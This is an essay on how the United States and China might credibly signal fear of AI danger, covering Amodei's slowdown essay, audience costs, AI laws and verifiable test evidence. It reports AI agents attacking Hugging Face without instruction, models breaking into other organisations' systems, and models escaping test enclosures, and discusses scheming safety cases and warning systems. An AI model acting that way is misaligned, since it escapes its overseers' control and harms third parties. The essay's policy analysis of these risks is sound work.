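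The government's conduct that summer suggests more worry than the president's posts do. According to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026), the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June and then restricted access to OpenAI's. Trump boasted that he had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. The administration wants American companies to win, so it gave something up by holding back their best products. It had quarrelled with Anthropic before, so the ban may partly have been a punishment, but that would not explain why it restricted OpenAI too.

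Trump probably does not expect AI to take over the world, but his officials seem to have considered some AI models dangerous enough to restrict, if only because hackers might use them. Chinese officials who took "hoax" as a full account of American policy would have expected neither this concern nor the voluntary safety accord Trump signed with American companies about two weeks after the posts.

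### Who gains from talk of a race

Some Americans argue that companies taught Washington to talk about a race because it suited them. Transformer has collected examples going back almost a decade:

- In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.
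- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones.
- In 2024 a website paid for by Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".
- OpenAI's advice to the Trump administration on its AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in support of every proposal.

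These companies used the race argument to support opposite policies. Nvidia said that America would win by selling its chips abroad, while Anthropic said that America would win by keeping the best chips from China. A rival therefore learns little about a speaker's beliefs just from hearing him talk about a race.

The article also criticises the influence of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that paid for some of the research behind Biden's policy. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder, so the criticism is a reason to give the publication some extra trust.

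But lobbying is a poor guide to whether officials are sincere, because a successful lobbyist convinces them of what he says. Chinese planners have put most of their effort into spreading AI through the economy, and their main programme for this, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention artificial general intelligence. If American officials wrongly think that China is racing to build it, they will keep racing too, however much they fear AI. A Chinese observer who blames greed will then misjudge what might persuade them to stop.

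### The exchange of September 2026

On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei asked the industry to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and in the attack on Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had gone after targets without being told to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

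He proposed three steps, without asking anyone to stop training models. First, frontier companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access employees have. Anthropic promised to do this immediately, without waiting for other companies. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could check compliance.

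In the essay, Amodei also set a limit on how far democracies should slow down. He agreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world", in a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). He therefore thought American companies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead, and he wanted Washington to keep its chip controls.

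By that night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him. The replies from governments and state media came quickly:

- **Sunday 13 September:** The Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions for containing China. Trump dismissed the warnings while talking to reporters.
- **Monday 14 September:** China's foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Trump posted about a hoax and a conspiracy.
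- **Tuesday 15 September:** House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would cost America its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves, according to Qi.

A Western technology site, The Decoder, made the Cold War comparison before the Global Times did, using "Cold War playbook" in a June headline about an earlier essay by Amodei.

### Which ministry replied, and to what

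The foreign ministry's answer is well documented. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that spokesman Guo Jiakun was answering a question about the essay at a regular press conference. ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) links to the ministry's transcript.

Reports differ on what the commerce ministry was responding to. Stan reports that it was also responding to Amodei, and that it called his essay further proof that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony. ABC News reports that it was responding to a different American document, published a few days before the essay, in which the FBI and two other agencies accused Chinese developers of "distilling" American AI models, or extracting their abilities to build models of their own. The ministry called the accusation groundless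 and said that Washington wanted a monopoly.

Stan may have confused the two replies, although the ministry could have commented on both. The difference matters because the commerce ministry runs China's own export controls, so its rebuke could hint at retaliation, whereas a foreign ministry spokesman criticises foreigners' remarks most days.

Guo was probably using "fearmongering" to complain about fear of China, since he put it next to "confrontation" and "vicious competition", but an American could easily misread the word as a denial that AI is dangerous. The Global Times seems to have understood that he meant fear of China. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Chen (2026) wrote that no winner of a race could escape AI's risks, and described four incidents in which Anthropic's models had got into other organisations' systems. State media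 thus attacked Amodei's motives while repeating some of his evidence.

### The same demands from a sincere or an insincere speaker

Amodei wanted both a slowdown and chip controls. Whether someone in his position makes either demand depends on two separate fears:

| | Fears a Chinese lead | Does not fear a Chinese lead |
|---|---|---|
| **Fears AI** | Slow down together, and keep the chip controls | Slow down together, and trade away the controls if that gets a deal |
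| **Does not fear AI** | Keep the controls, and perhaps feign fear so that China slows down | Keep building, and sell the chips |

Amodei's essay is good evidence that he fears a Chinese lead but much weaker evidence that he fears AI, because someone who cared only about the lead might have made the same two demands. Suppose a Chinese official is sure that Amodei fears a Chinese lead and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that he also fears AI. If someone with both fears would write such an essay 90 percent of the time, and someone who feared only a Chinese lead would do so 60 percent of the time, reading it should raise the official's estimate that Amodei fears AI from 50 to 60 percent.

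Amodei's defenders can reply that someone who feared both AI and an autocracy's lead would say this. In his plan, the two demands depend on each other. If American companies can safely slow down only by as much as they are ahead, chip controls that lengthen their lead also give them more time for safety research. In an essay that June, Amodei had listed export controls alongside transparency laws among the policies that safety advocates favoured.

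Amodei's record supports this reply up to a point. Anthropic's statement on the 2025 Paris summit had already paired AI's risks with the need for democracies to keep the lead, so he did not invent the combination for September. He had also changed his mind about slowing down. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, recalls that in January Amodei called AI an existential risk but thought slowing down impossible, since autocracies would carry on. The Hugging Face attack is a believable reason for the change. A less flattering one is that Anthropic was by then ahead of its competitors, and the leader has most to gain from a pause that everyone keeps.

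A Chinese official could learn more from what Amodei does with the lead. Someone who wants it for safety should be willing to slow down until China has almost caught up, while someone who wants it for power will keep finding reasons to preserve it. Reports of the essay differ on which Amodei proposed. Bauschard understood him to mean that companies could slow down by the full length of the lead, but Chen wrote that any slowdown had to preserve it. Amodei promised that pacing would not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI", which does little to reassure a Chinese reader.

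Beijing would have a reason to refuse his terms even if it thought him completely sincere. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States also restricted China's access to computing power. Anthropic argues in its scenarios for 2028 that China is most likely to cooperate on safety if America has already secured its advantage in chips. That approach might work on a government that had given up hope of winning, but a country that wanted to win first and talk afterwards would make the same argument.

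Beijing thought Anthropic's slowdown plan would hold China back, but some Western critics worried that it would help China. Leavy (2026) made this case in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, and also argued that Trump's instincts about the race were right.

### What the warning cost Anthropic

In one of his posts, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant it as a criticism, but a company that asks for rules that would ruin it is unusually believable. Amodei's plan was much gentler. He wrote that pacing would give companies time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and a plan that costs Anthropic less is weaker evidence that his fear is sincere.

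Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He accepts that Amodei's concern was genuine but still objects to letting the industry police itself. If the warning frightened investors, the share sale makes it somewhat more credible, because Anthropic would have been hurting its own sale. But some investors may have taken the warning only as a sign that the company's technology was immensely powerful, and Anthropic was also telling them about a $30 trillion market.

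Puel said that Anthropic's unilateral steps were the first by any AI laboratory, but modest. A company with no fear of AI might also let in evaluators, because their approval would reassure customers. Amodei's November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), reported that Anthropic had started working with evaluators. It also proposed legal speed limits on AI that improves itself. Amodei still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", but said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

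Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, proposed a much larger sacrifice: pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", before trying to negotiate. He thinks making AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so the United States will need China's agreement anyway. A pause would be much harder to dismiss as a trick than an essay was, because a company interested only in its lead would not want one. It would also be risky if China kept going. If negotiations failed, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible.

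### A company head mistaken for a government

Stan complained that Beijing had treated a chief executive's personal blog post as if it were White House policy. Some of the Chinese experts offered a justification. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, argued that once people describe AI as decisive for national security, an AI company stops being an ordinary business and becomes "strategic infrastructure".

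Other things made the mistake easier. Amodei had quoted Bessent approvingly, and Bessent was about to lead the American side in talks with China on AI, according to the Center for American Progress. The FBI had accused Chinese developers of copying Anthropic's Claude days earlier, so a reader could suspect the company and the government of working together. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, mocked Amodei for behaving like a diplomat and noted reports that Altman would attend the state dinner for Xi.

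But Amodei was asking Washington to do things it did not want to do. In January, while Trump was easing the ban on selling H200 chips to China, Amodei had called the sales "crazy" and compared them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Beijing could not sensibly treat his essay as an American offer.

Chinese scholars gave more varied readings than the editorials did. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University observed that Anthropic competes with Chinese companies that give their models away, a point about a company's motives rather than a government's. Xin Qiang of Fudan University thought American politicians feared that China would catch up faster if they slowed down, and warned against using AI governance to lock in an existing advantage. A detailed earlier analysis from Fudan University explained that the pause Anthropic had suggested before September was meant to have laboratories in several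 countries stop together, with verification, and would need both China and the United States to take part.

Distrust of Anthropic extended beyond state media. Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher whose blog post Zhang translated, wrote that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. He was already worried about where AI was leading, so he might have been a sympathetic reader of Amodei's warning. Engineers like him are also among the few people in China who could check the warning's technical claims, and they are less likely to do so if they have already decided that Amodei wants to keep China behind.

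## Using laws at home to prove fear

Chinese state media could dismiss Amodei's essay because his plan would have held China back. A government can avoid that objection by restricting AI in its own country, including its own programmes, whatever its rival does. Such *domestic self-binding* can persuade a rival that the fear is real for three reasons. First, engineers have to give up work now that a government without that fear would want finished. Second, the restriction applies even if the rival doesn't stop, whereas a government that offers to stop only if its rival does gives up nothing when the rival refuses. Third, leaders who later break or repeal the law have to do so in front of their own courts, legislators and voters.

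Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, expects the two countries to make their most important AI safety decisions at home rather than with each other. He wants each to reduce the risks for its own security, whatever the other does. He also thinks American negotiators should walk away if Chinese officials only want to trade safety measures for looser chip controls. A safety law passed without asking for anything in return is better evidence of fear than the same law traded for chips, which mostly shows that the government wants chips.

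### The price of breaking a promise

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) introduced the theory of audience costs, the punishment leaders face at home for backing down. It models a crisis as a contest of endurance in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. The audience cost of backing down rises as the public confrontation goes on. Leaders who care little about the dispute tend to back down early, while that cost is low, so a leader who persists can show the other side how much the dispute matters to them. Fearon expected democracies to signal more credibly because their leaders face larger audience costs.

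The political scientist Jessica Weeks replied that autocrats have audiences too, made up of the party bosses, generals and other insiders who keep them in power. Those insiders must have the motive and the ability to act together against the leader, and foreigners must be able to see that they might do so. In her analysis of military disputes, Weeks found that democracies were no better at generating audience costs than most autocracies.

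China only partly meets her conditions. Its ruling party has a large elite, but Xi removed the presidential term limit in 2018 and has no obvious challenger. Foreigners also see little of what happens inside the party, just as Western observers saw only part of what happened when Malenkov's Soviet colleagues punished him for his warning about nuclear war.

Scholars still dispute whether audience costs exist, as *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* explains. They are hard to measure because leaders who expect to be punished for breaking a promise avoid making it, so the punishment never happens. Trager (2024), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, describes a 2007 study by Michael Tomz that found no evidence that presidents can control the size of these costs before fighting starts. Fearon's argument depends on that control, because it holds that leaders prove their resolve by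 choosing to raise their audience costs.

Case studies of past crises also found no dovish public that punished a leader merely for failing to carry out a threat, and authoritarian governments threatened by democracies did not reason about audience costs as the theory assumes. Officials in Beijing might likewise not expect American voters to punish a president who abandoned a pause. *Demonstrating Restraint* also expresses doubt that voters would punish broken promises to foreign adversaries.

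A law avoids some of these problems because it creates obligations to people at home. Prosecutors can charge an engineer who breaks it even if voters aren't paying attention, and a company that obeys it will complain about a competitor that cheats. But officials can quietly stop enforcing a law, so the consequences of abandoning it depend partly on who would notice.

### Five tests for a law

Laws about AI differ greatly in how much fear they reveal. A rival can ask five questions about any of them, and each "yes" makes the law better evidence:

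1. Does it bind the government's own programmes, including military ones? A government that fears losing control of AI has as much reason to fear its army's AI as a company's.
2. Does it slow the development of frontier AI? If companies can comply without delaying anything, a confident government would give up little by passing it.
3. Is it hard to reverse? A leader who can cancel a rule with a signature has risked little by adopting it.
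4. Can a rival see whether people obey it?
5. Is it hard to explain by any motive other than fear of catastrophe?

The table applies these questions to the main laws, orders and pledges up to December 2026.

| | Binds the state and military | Slows frontier AI | Hard to reverse | Rival can see compliance | Hard to explain otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **China's registration and testing rules** | No | Barely | No, regulators can rewrite them | Partly | No, they serve censorship |
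| **China's 2026 guidelines on AI agents** | No sign of it | Barely | No | Barely | Partly |
| **US executive order of 2023** | Mostly no | No | No, revoked in 2025 | Barely | Partly |
| **California's SB 53** | No | Barely | Partly | Partly | Mostly yes |
| **White House Accord, 2026** | No | No | No | Partly | No, it helps ward off legislation |
| **Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (proposed)** | Unclear | Yes | Fairly, if passed | Partly | Mostly yes |
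| **EU AI Act** | No, military AI is exempt | Barely | Partly, amended in 2026 | Partly | No |

### China regulates what the public sees

Since 2023 China has required companies to register and test many generative AI services before offering them to the public. Sheehan considers China's AI rules the most extensive and detailed in the world, and thinks they have not dramatically slowed innovation. That gives other countries a good reason to study the rules, but it also makes the rules a weak signal of fear, because a government that saw no danger in AI could adopt them too without dramatically slowing innovation.

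The early rules were meant to stop AI from disrupting the state's control of information. The party would want them even if it were certain that AI could never escape human control. CSET counted registration requirements among the sunk costs that can reveal a government's intentions, but this requirement reveals little about fear of AI because it also helps the party censor. Foreigners can look up which services the regulator has registered, but not how those services performed in their tests.

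The rules also apply mainly to services offered to the public. A company can train and use a powerful model internally without registering it, and the rules don't cover the army at all. They therefore do little about models escaping from test enclosures, which worried the cybersecurity official Wang Lihong.

Censorship is a poor explanation for the May 2026 guidelines on AI agents, which tell developers to detect and block improper actions by their agents. An agent can act improperly, for example by breaking into a computer, without spreading forbidden opinions. But customers want agents that won't delete their files, and police want fewer hacks, so a government unworried about catastrophe could have issued the same guidelines. They would be much better evidence of fear if Beijing turned them into a law that covered agents inside laboratories and the armed forces.

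### Washington revokes an order and half restores it

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests, but it did not limit what they could train. It left military and intelligence uses mostly to a separate memorandum. Companies reported to U.S. officials, so a foreign government could not have checked whether they complied.

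Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The Republican platform had promised the repeal, so keeping the order would have disappointed his supporters. A domestic audience can punish a leader for restraint as well as for abandoning it, so a rival state should find out whether the audience wants restraint.

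In June 2026 Trump signed an order that brought back part of the idea. The order lets the government examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, but companies take part voluntarily. Newsday reports that he had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. According to PPC Land, the government cut the review period from 90 days in a draft to 30 after objections from the industry and from David Sacks.

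His hesitation is evidence that the administration saw some danger, because a government that saw none would have had no reason to risk its edge. It also shows how little of that edge the administration was willing to risk. A rival cannot easily check whether the reviews are happening, because the framework for them is confidential. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), organised by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), asked Trump that September to publish it. The administration's decision to take Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days was better evidence of worry than the order, because it caused an actual delay.

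### What a Californian law can show

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes large frontier developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report dangers. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, a small sum for a frontier developer. Lawsuits could add to the cost. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* mentions a class action over the Hugging Face attack, which cites SB 53 in arguing that OpenAI can't escape blame by saying its agents acted on their own.

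Motives other than fear explain SB 53 less well than they explain most laws. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes models that evade their developers' control, which has nothing to do with censorship. Its heaviest duties fall only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it is hard to argue that large companies wanted it in order to burden small ones.

SB 53 is evidence that Californian politicians are worried, but California does not make American foreign policy or command an army. The federal government's reaction to such laws is evidence about Washington. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI legislation, describes a White House proposal to override state AI laws. Congress had not enacted the proposal when the database recorded it in July. A Chinese official who cited SB 53 as proof of American fear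 would have to explain why the president wanted the power to override it.

### Six companies promise to police themselves

On 29 September 2026 Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The name could easily mislead foreign readers. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the Accord does not show that he expects machines to surpass people.

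The companies promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended. They also accepted outside audits and a review by an independent committee of each company's board. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but Duball found no means of enforcing them.

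Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said after the meeting that there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". If he is right, a rival can learn little about fear from the Accord, because a company that gives up nothing for safety looks the same whether or not it is afraid. The companies also had a commercial reason to sign, since they are among the largest in the industry and can afford auditors, and a voluntary pact makes it easier for Trump and Congress not to pass a law.

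In December the government and the companies added deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form a team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have a board committee review them. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

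These dates will at least let outsiders catch a company that misses one. A foreign government should watch for something more expensive, such as a company holding back a profitable model because an auditor found a fault. If that happened repeatedly and the White House supported the auditors, the Accord would start to look like evidence of fear.

### A ban that would really cost something

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules. People who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone built.

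Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that the bill would outlaw systems that leading companies already use. It would ban any AI with one of six "precursor" traits, the first being the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. It would also apply to models that companies use only internally, which China's registration rules mostly miss. ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, called banning advances in AI a "profound mistake" because it would delay medical, scientific and economic benefits. These critics may be right that the United States would give up too much, but that sacrifice is also why a rival would find the law hard to dismiss.

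The bill is weaker on military programmes. It applies to any "person or entity", and American courts usually presume that "person" in a statute leaves out the federal government unless Congress indicates otherwise. To convince Beijing, the text would have to name the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. The sponsors also want to use export controls to stop superintelligence from being built anywhere, and Chinese officials would probably notice that first. However, the bill also threatens American researchers with prison, which a government that only wanted to contain China would be unlikely to do.

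So far, Sanders and Casar's bill to ban artificial superintelligence is evidence of what the two legislators and their supporters believe. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) says it is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, although some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it. *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that Trump told the United Nations in the same week that America would keep its lead over China. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against AI that builds better AI, which he thinks some Republicans might support. If Congress passed such a bill over the president's objections, it would show that Congress was afraid but the president was not.

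### Europe restricts an industry it mostly lacks

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and it carries large fines. The accompanying code of practice lists loss of control among these risks. But the act exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and it lets developers train models of any size.

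Europe also gives up less by restricting frontier AI than the United States or China would, because European companies build little of it and much of the burden falls on American companies. European politicians had other reasons to pass the act, including protecting consumers and fundamental rights and setting common rules for the single market. An American could also suspect them of wanting to hold back foreign competitors.

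In July 2026 the EU postponed the act's duties for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment took effect six days before the first of those duties were due. It left the rules for the most capable models in place, so it is poor evidence that Europeans had stopped worrying about losing control of AI. It does suggest that laws may not last long, since the European Parliament and the member states had to agree to the change and still did so within about eight months of the first proposal.

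### A law that would pass all five tests

None of these measures comes close to passing every test, but a government could design one that does. It could start with a limit on compute, the number of calculations used to train an AI model. The limit would apply by name to companies, state laboratories, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. Legislators could set it at the compute used for the largest model already trained in the country, so that it stopped the next generation.

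A fixed limit would become weaker as engineers learned to get more from each calculation. The regulator should therefore be free to lower it, but raising it should take a new vote and six months' public notice. One American Congress cannot stop a later one from repealing a law, and Chinese leaders can change theirs even more easily, but the notice period would give a rival time to restart its own work if it had also slowed down. Foreign inspectors would check the large data centres, including military ones, using methods both sides accepted.

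Such a law would be hard to explain without fear of catastrophe. It would not help censors, because small models can produce forbidden content too. It would not restrict ordinary uses of AI, and it would hurt a country's leading companies most. But it would fail the separating condition in a country that could not get enough chips to exceed the limit anyway.

Most frightened governments would still refuse to pass such a law, so a rival should learn much more from its passage than from its absence. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a government is seriously afraid. If one in five frightened governments would pass the law and only one in a hundred confident ones would, the rival should raise its estimate to 95 percent if the law passes but lower it only to about 45 percent if it doesn't. The lack of a strict AI law in Washington or Beijing is therefore weak evidence that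 leaders there are calm.

### If the rival takes advantage

A rival may keep developing AI and catch up. Casar acknowledged that this is why some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. A government can reduce this danger only by accepting a weaker signal.

For example, a leader that is twelve months ahead could stop for three months unconditionally, and extend the halt only if its rival passed a comparable law. If the rival ignored the halt, the lead would shrink to nine months, but the leader would learn that its rival was either unafraid or unwilling to trust it. But three months may not be enough to prove fear, because an unafraid leader might gladly risk them for a joint freeze that protected the rest of its lead.

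### If a later government repeals it

The repeal of Biden's order shows that such measures may not last. That matters less if the purpose is to prove what the present government believes. A president who stopped his own country's most advanced AI projects would have given strong evidence of his fear even if his successor restarted them. The risk of repeal matters much more if the rival is deciding whether to slow down for years in return.

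The rival would then want to know how likely the law is to last. If the chance of repeal were 20 percent each year, the law would have a 41 percent chance of surviving four years. If it were 5 percent, the law's chance would be 81 percent. Support from both parties would do more to keep the law in place than severe penalties, since a new majority can abolish a 20-year prison sentence as easily as a fine.

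### If a secret programme escapes the law

*Demonstrating Restraint* points out that a rival has to believe both that the AI systems it knows about follow the rules and that there are no others. Ruling out hidden data centres might require tracking much of a country's computing power. This objection is hardest to answer for the armed forces because they keep many legitimate secrets.

A ban can fail badly without inspection, as the ban on biological weapons did. In 1969 President Richard Nixon unilaterally renounced these weapons and ordered the destruction of American stocks. Ken Alibek, who later helped run the Soviet biological weapons programme, wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme. Western governments did not learn how large it was until a senior Soviet scientist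 defected in 1989.

That history is a reason to include inspectors and also to protect insiders. A secret frontier AI project would need many skilled engineers, and a domestic law would make each of them a potential criminal and a potential witness. SB 53 already protects some employees who report dangers to the authorities. A government with nothing to hide could extend that protection to people in its military laboratories and let them speak to foreign inspectors.

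## Giving a rival evidence it can check

Foreign inspectors can confirm that a country has stopped building frontier AI, but not that it had a good reason to stop. A frightened government can also try to give its rival evidence of the danger. If Chinese engineers could make one of their own models escape from a test environment by following American instructions, Beijing could judge the danger without deciding whether Washington was sincere. Those instructions would be *verifiable evidence*, meaning information about AI danger that a rival can check without trusting the sender.

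### Why silence should give a government away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately studied sellers who know how good their products are and can prove it. In their models, a seller can keep quiet but cannot lie. Both found that buyers still learn the truth, because buyers assume that a quiet seller has something to hide. Economists call this *unravelling*.

Suppose government A has proof of how dangerous AI is, and the danger is 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 on a scale of 100. Government B knows that A has the proof and thinks the five levels are equally likely. A wants B to be as cautious as possible, so it wants B's estimate of the danger to be high. A can show the proof or say nothing.

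| Findings A would keep quiet about | B's estimate if A is silent | Findings A would now rather reveal |
|---|---|---|
| **10, 30, 50, 70, 90** | 50 | 70 and 90 |
| **10, 30, 50** | 30 | 50 |
| **10, 30** | 20 | 30 |
| **10** | 10 | None |

If A never showed its proof, B would guess the average, 50, so A would rather reveal a finding of 70 or 90. Once B expects that, it takes silence to mean 10, 30 or 50, so A does better to reveal a 50 as well. This continues until A hides only a finding of 10, which B can infer. B therefore learns the truth in every case, even though A wants to exaggerate. With cheap talk, A could call the danger high whatever it had found.

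The argument also applies to a government that wants to look in control of its AI. If it could prove its models were safe but did not do so, its rival should assume the worst.

### Why AI evidence stays hidden

Unravelling depends on B knowing that A has proof. Suppose there is only a 50 percent chance that A has studied the question. A may then be silent because it is ignorant, and if A says nothing, B's estimate settles at about 41. A reveals findings of 50 or more and hides a 10 or a 30. If A knows the danger is only 10, it can leave B's estimate at about 41 without lying.

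A laboratory that runs many tests can hide even more. Suppose a harmless model fails any given test 5 percent of the time, a dangerous one fails half the time, and B initially thinks the two are equally likely. If both governments choose one test in advance and the model fails it, B should become 91 percent sure that the model is dangerous. But if A privately runs 20 tests and truthfully reports one failure, B should be only 61 percent sure, because a harmless model would fail at least one of the 20 about 64 percent of the time.

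Evidence can also give away what a country's AI can do. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials told the South China Morning Post that safety talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. The officials were arguing for talks, but their reasoning could also lead a Chinese official to share very little.

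In the example with five findings, suppose that showing the proof harms A as much as a 25-point fall in B's estimate would. A would still reveal a 90 or a 70, so B takes silence to mean 30. Revealing a 50 would raise B's estimate by only 20 points, so A keeps it secret and the unravelling stops. In practice, showing proof is probably most harmful to the owner when the finding is most alarming. A model that can break into well-defended computers is frightening, but it is also a weapon, and its owner will not want to explain how it works.

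### Two laboratories with private warnings

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), examines what happens when competitors distrust each other's evidence. In the model, two AI laboratories each have a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

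The first result is what the paper calls a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis means that a system stays in its old state after the conditions that put it there have changed. Because the laboratories are afraid of losing their place in the race, they set the level of risk at which they would act too high, and even compelling warnings do not lead them to act together. Suppose each laboratory would start the safety project alone only if its warning system showed a risk above 80 percent, but would join a project already under way at 30 percent. If both systems show 60 percent, neither laboratory moves. If both laboratories were already working on the project, 60 percent would be more than enough to keep them going.

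The second result is that a laboratory can undermine trust in everything it and its rival share if it shows only its most alarming evidence to make a warning seem more severe. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence for itself.

A laboratory that is well ahead will probably see a new danger first, when its rival has no comparable model to test. If the lead is twelve months, the follower may be unable to check the leader's warning for most of a year, and by then it may be too late to pause. The leader can either wait or give up part of its lead by helping the follower check sooner.

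The paper also assesses how easily laboratories could manipulate current warning systems. It offers a simplified way to score warnings, based on a published safety case for scheming. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and scheming means that an AI secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Agreed scores might make cherry-picking harder, because a laboratory would have to explain missing entries. But the trap and the damage from selective disclosure are results from a theoretical model, so they do not show how often real laboratories behave this way.

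### When the players are states

Governments get much of their evidence about frontier AI from companies, which may have held some of it back, so a government can pass on a misleading warning in good faith. A rival also learns less from a government's silence than from a company's, because states routinely keep so much secret. Lying is also safer for a state, because no court could punish a foreign ministry for faking test results, while a company that did so would risk lawsuits and prosecution at home.

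States do have spies, who may find out what a rival left out. They also have authority over every laboratory in their territory, so two governments could in principle escape the threshold trap by ordering all their companies to start safety work at the same measured level of risk. Two competing companies cannot do this alone.

Even evidence that both sides accept may not slow them down. The winner-takes-nearly-everything model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts that a limited AI disaster would barely affect the race, and might speed it up, unless it led to a change in the players' incentives, such as new liability rules. In a different model, summarised in *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026), every equilibrium ends in disaster when firms have little trust in each other, but endless racing becomes very unlikely when they have a lot. Stopping can also be self-enforcing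 if each firm quickly detects that another has carried on. Proof of danger is therefore most useful when there is also a way to see what the rival does next.

### Letting the rival run the test

A video of a model misbehaving would persuade few rivals, because a laboratory can train a model to misbehave. A test method is better evidence because the rival can run it on its own models, which the sender has had no chance to rig. This has arguably happened already without a treaty, when the Chinese state institute CAICT repeated some tests of frontier models. A Chinese minister who would ignore an American company's report might listen to CAICT.

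The two governments could also test a model that both already have. American testers could demonstrate a fault in one of China's open models without exposing American secrets, and Chinese testers could repeat the demonstration the same day. But the result might not apply to more advanced models that neither side has released. Some methods are also too dangerous to share, because a good test of whether AI can attack a power grid may teach the recipient how to attack one.

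Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects cooperation to begin with limited technical exchanges that leave out sensitive details, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Such exchanges seem a realistic start and would improve both countries' tests, but a rival given only harmless details would learn little about the most worrying models.

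### What a visit to a data centre can prove

Inspections of computing sites can show what AI systems a country is building, but not whether those systems are dangerous. Inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use. The researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips should also occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, so that inspectors could later check the developer's account of the training.

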